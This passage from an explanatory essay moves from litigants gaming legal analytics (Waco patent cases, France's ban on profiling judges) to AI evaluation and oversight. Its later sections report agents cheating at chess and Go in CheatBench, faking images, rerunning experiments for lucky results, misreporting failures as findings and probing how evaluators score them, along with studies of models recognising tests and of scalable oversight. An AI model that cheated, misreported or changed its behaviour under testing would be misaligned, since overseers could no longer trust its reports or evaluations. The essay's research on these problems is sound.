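That threat works only if the adjuster is free to offer more than the program's figure. The 2010 agreement barred Allstate from paying adjusters extra for settling close to Colossus's figure. That same month, an Arkansas lawyer who represents injured people complained on the blog Arkansas Truck Attorney (2010) about often having to sue Allstate policyholders because the company's adjusters seemed bound by their computers.

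This account comes from one lawyer who earns a living by bringing such claims, and it doesn't measure how much more the clients received. Comparing trial awards with settlements would not be enough, because lawyers tend to take their strongest cases to trial. A fair test would have to compare similar claims and subtract the cost of the trial.

Libratus repaired gaps in its strategy overnight because they cost it chips. An insurer has less reason to correct an estimate that is too low, since the insurer saves money whenever a claimant accepts. If the insurer also leaves expensive claims out of the data used to tune its software, the cases in which claimants' lawyers did well will never raise later offers.

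### Choosing the judge in Waco

Patent owners in Texas found an easier way to influence who would decide their cases. Most US federal courts assign each new case to a judge at random, but plaintiffs in the Western District of Texas could in effect choose their judge, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2022) explains. They could choose which division to file in, and the Waco division had only one district judge, Alan Albright.

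Albright, a former patent litigator who became a judge in 2018, openly invited patent lawyers to file in Waco. Greenberg Traurig's *Patent Cases Filed in Waco, Texas No Longer Automatically Assigned* (2022) reports that he received close to 29% of the patent cases filed over three years.

These plaintiffs chose Albright's court because it was favourable to them, not to escape analysis. According to Lex Machina, he was the country's most active district judge for new patent cases, so defendants had plenty of rulings to study. They could use those rulings to learn what to expect, but not to get a different judge.

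On 25 July 2022 the district's chief judge, Orlando Garcia, ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco go at random to one of 12 judges, including Albright. If all 12 received equal shares, a plaintiff's chance of getting Albright fell from 100% to about 8%. Thompson Coburn (2022), another law firm, thinks that criticism from the Senate Judiciary Committee and rulings by the appeals court for patent cases probably prompted the order.

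The change came almost four years after Albright joined the court and did not affect earlier cases, so plaintiffs who had already filed kept the judge they had chosen. Albright kept 866 of the district's 906 open patent cases, according to Winston & Strawn's *New Policy Impacts Patent Case Assignments Filed in Waco* (2022).

The order also sent cases to judges on whom patent analytics had little or no data. Lex Machina's *Is this the end for Judge Alan Albright’s dominance* followed the first four cases filed after the order. Two went to Alia Moses, who had not had a patent case in nearly 20 years as a judge. Like a random starting position in Freestyle chess, these assignments left both sides without preparation, and only a rule-maker could impose them.

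### France's ban on profiling judges

A French law passed in 2019 makes it a crime to reuse the identities of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their jobs. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. *Amendement n° 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018) introduced the ban to prevent rankings that would label one judge as harsher than another, or as more likely to side with women than with men.

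The ban applies to identified judges, so companies can still analyse rulings by court or type of claim. Philippe Glaser, a Paris lawyer, told Legal Futures that he expected the ban to have little effect on these companies. French judges decide most cases in panels, and a joint ruling reveals little about any one judge.

Judges' names still appear in published rulings unless a judge can show a risk to someone's safety or privacy. Anyone willing to break the law could therefore profile judges in private, which would be hard to detect. The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), a judges' union, argues that the dangers of publishing names have largely come about, including forum shopping, in which litigants pick the court they expect to favour them. The union has an interest in protecting its members, and its claim is not a count of cases.

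In July 2025 a working group set up by the justice minister recommended removing the names of all judges, clerks and lawyers from the public database, mainly in response to insults and threats against judges on social media. Its report for the Ministère de la Justice proposed letting legal publishers and software companies get fuller versions under contract, possibly for a fee. The ban on profiling would have stayed in force, but the public would have lost information that companies with contracts could still get.

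An article in a 2026 criminal justice bill would have hidden the names of judges, prosecutors and clerks. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, objected that well-funded companies could build their own databases or reconstruct the missing information, while citizens and independent researchers could not. Houlié (2026), in *Amendement n° 6*, added that hiding names would make case law harder to analyse and the law less predictable. The National Assembly adopted both amendments in June, and the final text, *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes* (Sénat, 2026), does not hide judges' names.

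K/Bidi and colleagues' objection applies to any attempt to weaken an opponent's software by withholding data. Someone who goes to court once in a lifetime would lose the most, because they have only what is public, while a large insurer or law firm has its own records from thousands of cases.

### Novel arguments and unfamiliar courts

A litigant can also try to move the dispute away from the past cases the opponent's software has analysed, by making an argument that no court has ruled on or by filing in a court that rarely hears such cases. The software's estimate is then based on cases that may not be comparable, and the opponent who relies on it may settle for too much or prepare for the wrong dispute.

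Precedent limits how far a lawyer can depart from familiar arguments. A trial judge has to follow higher courts' rulings, so a new argument can succeed only where those rulings leave room for it, or after an appeal that the client has to pay for. Even where there is room, a judge has good reason to be wary of a new argument, because a judge who accepts it has no similar decision to cite and risks reversal. In US federal courts, a lawyer who presents a frivolous argument for changing the law also risks a penalty.

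An unfamiliar court has a similar drawback, because the litigant's own lawyer knows no more about it than the opponent does. The opponent may also ask for a transfer to another court.

A lawyer can usually present a new argument alongside the usual one and let the judge choose, whereas a chess player who tries a sideline gives up the main line for that game. If the usual argument had a 50% chance of succeeding, the new one had a 30% chance, and the two were independent, at least one would succeed 65% of the time. The real gain is usually smaller, because a judge who dislikes a party's case may reject both arguments, and a weak argument can make a strong one less convincing.

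Finding out how often lawyers do this to defeat prediction software is much harder than seeing what happened in Waco. Anyone can count the cases filed in a court, but a brief does not show whether its author chose an argument to get round an opponent's software or because they thought it was right.

Surprise also wears off quickly in litigation. Lawyers generally have to set out their main legal arguments in writing, and the other side gets time to reply before a judge rules. Nakamura had to answer Sindarov's unexpected castling with his clock running and no engine, but a lawyer often has days or weeks to answer an unexpected argument in a brief, and can use any software available.

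## Testing AI systems on problems they have not seen

A language model taking a test usually has to rely on what it already knows and what it can work out, so people who measure what these models can do try to write problems the models have not seen before. Leading models now solve many of these problems, sometimes within months of a test's release. Some tests are so unusual that a model can tell they are tests.

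### When the answers are in the training data

A benchmark is a standard set of test problems with a rule for scoring them. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Evaluators call this contamination. It can inflate scores, and the same can happen when people test malware detectors or legal software on old cases.

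Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a random 30% of a benchmark's problems and can solve 40% of all the problems by reasoning. It gets all the memorised problems right and 40% of the others, so it scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58%. On new problems of the same difficulty it would score 40%.

New test problems can quickly end up in the training data of later models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a January 2026 paper that the agents had not seen. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15% of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training. Newer models that had probably trained on the paper came out before the write-up was ready. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, and it searched the code it was given for the method's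 name. It still fell short of the original, so remembering the idea was not enough to carry it out well, but the task no longer measured these models' ability to invent.

Evaluators can limit contamination by keeping the problems private, but outsiders then can't check the questions or answers, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the problems to its developer's servers. Evaluators can also write new problems, but these stay new only until someone publishes the solutions.

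A third remedy is to keep adding problems and record the date of each. *PHYRD* (2026), a physics benchmark, starts with 106 problems and will add dated ones drawn from newly published research. An evaluator can then score a model only on problems newer than its training data, much as Pendlebury and colleagues tested malware classifiers in time order. In 43 of the first 106 problems, the model has to work out what happens when a condition in a published result changes, so remembering the result is not enough. Maintaining a benchmark like this takes a lot of work, because someone has to check the assumptions, solutions and scoring rules at every update.

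### Fifty unpublished physics problems

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. The answers had to be easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its parameters. Before AI, a typical problem would have taken a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields much longer.

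Five AI agents tried all 50 problems without hints, once with web search and once without:

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra cost about $2.33 per problem. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because each agent had only one attempt under each condition. GLM did worse with web search mainly because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems.

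Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the specialists rechecked those problems, they found the errors in their own solutions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found faulty grading when experts re-marked leading physics benchmarks, and concluded that models were close to the maximum score. Mistakes in an answer key can make a test look hard even after models have mastered it. Such mistakes are probably more common in new problems, which fewer people have checked.

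Contamination can't easily explain Astra's score, since to the best of Chandra and colleagues' knowledge none of the answers was public. But some contributors had used AI tools while solving their problems, so some answers could have leaked.

The methods needed to solve the problems were much more familiar than the answers. Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result by known techniques. Most agents lost little accuracy without web search, which suggests they had memorised much of the physics literature. As in chess, a strong system has little trouble with a new problem that resembles familiar ones.

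Weaker agents sometimes failed at the point where a problem differed from its source. One problem required the four-dimensional version of a calculation for five-dimensional spacetime. Gemini and GLM, with web search, used the published five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Claudico had made a similar mistake with unusual bets in poker.

One problem, which no agent solved, gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. Its author started from the equation and so knew far more than anyone trying to solve the problem, and the answer also depends on reading the question rather loosely. Chandra and colleagues think it should be possible to write more problems like this, but they wanted the test to represent ordinary research. Astra's 98% therefore doesn't show how it would do against someone looking for its weaknesses, just as KataGo's record against professionals did not predict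 its losses to Pelrine.

### Games without instructions

The physics problems were new, but physicists would recognise their type. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3 to test how well AI agents handle situations of an unfamiliar type. It consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Knowledge of language or facts about the world doesn't help. People can solve all the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

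Later models did no better at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often understood the effect of a single action but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the software used for this result carried the model's hidden reasoning over from one move to the next. With ARC Prize's standard software, which carries over only the notes a model chooses to write, Astra's best score was 62.7%. Much of Astra's remaining difficulty was therefore remembering what it had worked out.

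Astra also learned the games efficiently. At maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more trial and error than people even in games they could solve.

Astra probably had not memorised the solutions, because ARC Prize does not publish the games it used for these scores. But other games in the same format were public, and people had submitted nearly a million results on them, according to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. By 29 July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a score of 100% on the public set for Tycho, a system that pairs a language model with a program for building and testing models of each game. The individual games were new to Astra in September, but the format was six months old. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed goals and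 predictable rules, unlike much of the real world.

### Ordinary professional work

Some tests are hard but not especially novel. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Human judges compare an agent's work with the professional's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which they rate its work at least as good.

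In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

Better models account for only part of the rise. By mid-2026 agents could operate more than 30 professional programs, work on a project for up to 24 hours and revise it after criticism from a second agent. Projects that took people longer were no harder for the agents, so choosing longer projects isn't enough to make this kind of test harder.

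The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher gave agents three tasks that staff had done, and the agents failed all three. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger set of tasks, including graphic design and research planning. They graded the models' work as they would an employee's, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%.

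One of Astra's mistakes shows why 65% was not good enough. In a trial experiment, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. The agents did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

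In these results, the models seem to have had difficulty gathering the context, noticing when something had gone wrong and deciding what mattered. The results don't show that the models failed because the work was unfamiliar, since preparing a chart or planning an experiment is common enough in training data. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

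Tests on unseen problems also take a lot of human work to grade. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge, which it calibrated on the work of earlier models. The AI judge was far too generous to newer models, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% when people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its crude 3D model, which a judge could have noticed only by opening the 3D file. Owen and Bye also had to check their agents' claims by hand, because both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until luck improved their results.

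### How long an unfamiliar test stays hard

The results so far suggest that a hard new test may last anywhere from a few months to about two years:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1%, March 2026 | 99.9%, September 2026 | 6 months |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | 1 year |
| Research-level physics | Mostly unsolved, February 2025 | 98%, October 2026 | 20 months |

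The two physics results come from different tests. The earlier one is from *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which also used problems that were not from public collections.

No agent has yet scored 90% on the Remote Labor Index, but the scores so far allow a rough projection. The odds of success are the share of projects an agent completes to standard divided by the share it does not. These odds rose from about 0.026 to 0.70, or 27-fold, in just over a year. If they had grown at a steady rate, the score would have been about 17% shortly before the eight-month mark, close to the 15.8% that the Center for AI Safety measured. A score of 90% means odds of 9, another 13-fold increase. If the trend continued, the best agent would reach that score in nine or ten months, around late summer 2027, and the test would have lasted a little under two years.

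That projection could easily be wrong, because the last projects may be much harder than the rest or the judges may disagree about them. The table also leaves out tests that were never hard for models, such as AISI's Zero Energy network, which models broke into the first time AISI used it.

Evaluators often drop tasks once models can do them. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If evaluators keep only the tasks that models still fail, a test can look hard for years while covering a narrower and narrower range of work.

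Tests that relied on novelty alone stayed difficult for the shortest time. ARC-AGI-3 had the most unfamiliar tasks in the table, yet its scores rose fastest, while the much more ordinary freelance projects are staying difficult for longer. With so few tests this is only suggestive, but a model that can explore a new situation and reason about it does have something similar to a chess program's search.

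None of the tests in the table involved a search for failures like the search that exposed KataGo's trouble with rings, so a system that scores well on them may still have a persistent weakness.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, hide what it can do, or take a risk because nothing real seems to be at stake.

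Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best of nine models scored 0.83 overall, and the top score on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model scored below a simple human baseline.

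*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and 746 transcripts. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Part of any such score may depend on which model appears in the transcript, since all the models tended to rate conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini.

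In both studies, researchers asked the models directly whether they were being tested. Li and colleagues treat the models' scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. But that assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

Developers also look for signs that a model suspects, without being prompted, that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows that the share of test responses mentioning a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that such remarks were significantly more common than in earlier models, but that awareness of being tested had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

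Counting the remarks in which models suggest they have noticed a test misses a lot. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and the classifiers could tell tests from real conversations. Yet in more than 93.9% of the samples, the models wrote nothing to suggest they had noticed a test.

Anthropic used a related method on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, internal activity in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests suggested that the model was considering whether it was being tested. Clear signs of this awareness appeared in 7.6% of individual conversation turns, and in about six-sevenths of those the model wrote nothing about it.

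The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) contains the newest measurement, which compares safety tests with ordinary use. Beam mentioned testing about as often in both, except in tests of whether users could talk the model out of its safeguards. This is a better comparison than a count from the tests alone, but Beam's developers acknowledge that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

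A model's awareness that it is being tested can change the results that evaluators care about most. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they explicitly reasoned that they were being tested. When researchers suppressed that reasoning, covert actions could become more common.

Strange scenarios are especially easy to recognise as tests. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from tests of whether the model would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model had often written that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic was not confident that it would behave the same way in a real emergency.

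The tests were also variants of only three basic scenarios, which made the problem worse. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test, and recognises each test 80% of the time. With 20 unrelated tests, it would have to recognise all of them to escape detection, which would happen only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). If the 20 tests were variants of one scenario, the model would tend to recognise all of them or none, and might escape detection nearly 80% of the time.

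Evaluators can't assume that a test's scoring will stay secret. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents had tried to find out how an evaluation scored them.

Evaluators can make a test harder to detect by taking a real conversation, removing the model's last reply and having a new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues found that this leaves traces of the original model's style, even when the new model rewrites several replies. The method also covers only situations that users have already brought to a model. To test how a model would act in an emergency that has never happened, an evaluator still has to invent one, and the model may detect that it is invented.

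## Whether human overseers can keep an advantage

Testers can usually find something that a strong model still does badly. An overseer is a person or body responsible for checking, testing and correcting an AI system. Overseers might hope to use such gaps as Pelrine used KataGo's trouble with rings, to stay on top of a system that outperforms them at most tasks. The argument goes like this:

1. An AI system's competence is uneven, so even a system that is better than people on average does some things badly.
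2. Overseers can choose the setting in which they deal with the system.
3. They can therefore keep the upper hand by moving any dispute with the system to a setting where it is weak.

A dispute here means any question on which overseers may need to overrule the system, such as whether its code is safe to run.

Go is good evidence that competence is uneven, since KataGo beats professionals but has lost to an amateur. The conclusion that human overseers can keep an advantage also depends on unstated assumptions: that overseers can find the settings where a system is weak, that the weaknesses last, and that outperforming the system in those settings settles the question the overseers care about.

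### Searching for weaknesses by program

Finding the ring attack took a great deal of computing, but other search methods need less. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) tested TiZero, a program that controls a team in simulated 11-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days, partly by self-play, and was far better than earlier programs.

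Their search program, MADRID, looks for starting positions in which another team would do better than TiZero. It compares TiZero with 51 reference teams, made up of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots. A goal for a team counts as 1 and a goal against it as −1. TiZero's regret in a position is the reference team's result against TiZero minus TiZero's result against itself. The search works as follows:

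1. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and gives each cell one slot per reference team. It starts with random positions.
2. It picks a stored position and shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. It plays a short episode from the new position, repeats it to reduce the effect of luck, and averages the regret.
4. If the regret is higher than that of the position already in the slot, the new position replaces it.

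On random positions, TiZero was stronger than every reference team. But in about 90% of the positions MADRID found, a supposedly weaker team did better. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. It always sprinted, which made it bad at stopping an opponent who walked with the ball.

MADRID can test a system without looking inside it, but it needs a simulator that can start from any position, an automatic score and thousands of trials. Football programs offer all three, though a system that advises a hospital or a ministry does not. The search also finds weak positions without measuring how often they would come up in a real match.

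### Checking answers without knowing the right one

Many questions can't be scored automatically, and if a system knows more than its overseers, they can't mark its answers either. They can still check the answers for contradictions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed rules for this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, of the form "if the questions are related in this way, the correct answers must be related in that way". When a system's answers break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the overseer can't tell which.

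Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 55% chance of not happening. The two should add up to 100%, so even someone who doesn't know the true chance can tell that the errors total at least 15 percentage points and that at least one forecast is off by 7.5 points or more.

Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They made changes that should leave the rating almost the same:

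| Change | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black had played it, Leela's estimate fell to 0%. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Evolving positions to cause contradictions produced up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling.

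Language models contradict themselves much more often. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of a set of logic questions correctly, but was consistent across rewordings only 86.6% of the time. The older o4-mini was consistent 96.9% of the time, so newer models aren't always more consistent. One type of question caused most of GPT-5.4's inconsistency. With that type excluded and reasoning switched on, its consistency was 97.7%.

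Developers can train some of these contradictions away, but the training can make others worse. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), further training made a forecasting model 75% better, on one measure, at keeping its forecast for "A and B" consistent with its forecasts for A and for B. The same training made it 46% worse at keeping its forecasts for an event and the event's opposite consistent. The method in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) groups related questions, compares the reasoning behind their forecasts and reconciles contradictory ones, which improved both consistency and accuracy.

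That is good for anyone who uses the forecasts, but it leaves overseers with fewer contradictions to find. An absence of contradictions also proves little, because a forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance will always pass the check on opposites even though its forecasts are useless.

### What an overseer can do that a player cannot

When Sindarov's preparation ran out, Nakamura still had to play him. Overseers, by contrast, can stop a system, refuse to release it or keep it away from certain tasks. A known weakness is therefore useful even to overseers who could not exploit it themselves. If they know that TiZero shoots into its own goal in certain positions, they can stop relying on it there without having to beat it.

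Restricting a system has a deviation cost, because either someone else has to do the work or it goes undone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system handles 50 risky tasks a day, each worth $10, and that each failure costs $200. If it fails on 10% of them, it earns $500 and loses $1,000 a day, so taking it off these tasks saves $500 a day. If it fails on only 2%, it loses $200 a day, so taking it off them costs $300 a day.

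As systems improve, restrictions reduce performance more and are harder to justify by average results. Overseers also have to recognise the risky tasks before the system does them. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances did not help with this, because it usually stayed high until the ring was nearly lost.

### An advantage in the wrong place

A player can win the game anywhere on the board, but an overseer usually needs the right answer to a particular question. This seems to be the argument's biggest difficulty. Pelrine could beat KataGo by surrounding a ring of its stones, but he couldn't use that skill to judge KataGo's advice about an ordinary opening. In the same way, a company that can't check a model's code doesn't solve that problem by finding that the model draws bad floor plans. The bad plans are a reason for caution, but they don't show whether the code is safe.

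People can also judge the work itself, but their judgement may be unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the systems more accurate.

An overseer also loses any advantage gained from a weakness when developers retrain the system and remove it. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, extended the approach behind MADRID to language models, with a program that evolves prompts to draw out harmful answers. The method helped make Meta's Llama 3 models safer, which an overseer should want. Keeping a weakness secret would preserve the overseer's advantage but leave users exposed to the fault.

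Overseers therefore can't expect to build up a lasting store of known weaknesses. At best they can keep finding new ones. The KataGo experiments suggest that this may remain possible for a long time, since new attacks succeeded after each repair, but each attack required another search.

### When the system changes the contest

Overseers gain little by choosing the setting if the system can change it. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ten kinds of assignment in which honest work was hard and cheating was possible. In one, an agent started a game of chess or Go from a winning position and had to beat a strong engine that it believed was another model's agent. The instructions presented the game as a test of the agent's own ability, but files in its workspace revealed a way to get an engine's help.

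Phan and colleagues counted an agent as cheating if it tried to get such help or to alter the game's files:

| Agent | Games with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% |

The instructions didn't explicitly forbid engine help, so some agents may have misunderstood the task. When Phan and colleagues added a sentence telling agents to solve the problem themselves, Astra and Fable stopped cheating at chess altogether, but Gemini still cheated in 73% of its games. The wording of the goal also mattered. In a separate chess test, Astra used the engine in 90% of games when the prompt referred to beating the best chess algorithms, but in 15% when it referred to showing its ability against other players.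 Each of these two percentages comes from only 20 games.

An overseer might choose chess because language models play it much worse than engines. In these tests, many agents responded by trying to turn the game into one between two engines. The overseer therefore has to choose the files, tools and scoring that the agent can reach, as well as the rules of the game.

Human overseers may be finding it harder to keep an advantage. On four other kinds of task, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and they cheated less often even when they found one. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the planted opportunities.

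A system can also steer a contest, within the rules, into situations that people know less well. Libratus did this by betting up to 20 times the pot. A system that makes its own plans might likewise choose ones its overseers have little experience judging, simply because those plans work.

### Capable, but after the wrong goal

So far, weakness in an unfamiliar setting has meant playing badly there. An AI system can also fail by staying skilful but using its skill for something its developers did not want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, called goal misgeneralisation. The paper distinguishes it from a failure of capability, in which the system does nothing sensible.

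Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably.

Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Further tests supported this explanation over the alternative that the agent was heading for the wall.

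The reward was correct, but in every training level "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same score. The reward therefore didn't favour either, and going right was probably easier to learn.

Even a few different levels help. If 2% of the training levels have a randomly placed coin, and an agent that always goes right hits it in 30% of those (an invented figure), that agent averages 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0.3 × 10 = 9.86 points. An agent that goes for the coin averages 10, so training now slightly favours the right goal. In the actual experiment, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

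*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun result and found another remedy. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of a training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere. But a maze game required more variety. Langosco's agent had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large part of the maze.

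Later work supports the distinction between capability and goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents that scored badly in new levels were mostly still good at reaching the substitute goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that if training can't distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the different one in new situations. It doesn't show how often this happens.

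Overseers who move a system to unfamiliar ground in the hope of gaining an advantage may find it as capable as before but working towards something else. Watching it one step at a time might not reveal this, because each of the CoinRun agent's jumps was good. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that checking a model's intermediate steps helps with errors that show up in a single step, mainly in mathematics. It finds no evidence that such checks catch an agent that pursues the wrong objective over a long task.

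The remedies in CoinRun also depended on knowing what to vary, which the researchers knew because they had put the coin in the same place on purpose. Overseers of a real system may not know which two goals its training has failed to separate.

### How oversight changes as the ability gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well a weaker system can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one side acts as overseer and the other tries to defeat the oversight. They measured the models' general ability using Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. A 400-point gap means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

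Each model also got separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as opponent in each game. If those ratings are *G* and *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Whether the overseer keeps an advantage depends on how fast each side's rating rises with general ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overseer would lead an opponent of equal general ability by 100 points, but faces one whose general ability is 400 points higher. If each extra point of general ability adds a point of skill at the game, the opponent leads by 300 points and the overseer wins 15% of the time. If it adds half a point, the overseer wins 36% of the time. If it adds nothing, the overseer keeps the 100-point lead and wins 64% of the time.

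Engels and colleagues also considered oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities of success multiply. Adding stages helps when the game favours the overseer enough. If the overseer's head start were 300 points instead of 100, and both sides gained a point of skill for each point of general ability, a single 400-point step would succeed 36% of the time and two 200-point steps would succeed 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of the time. With the 100-point head start, one step would succeed 15% of the time and two steps 13%.

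With the best number of stages for each game, they estimated these success rates at a gap of 400 points:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

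Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The estimated success rate generally fell as the gap grew.

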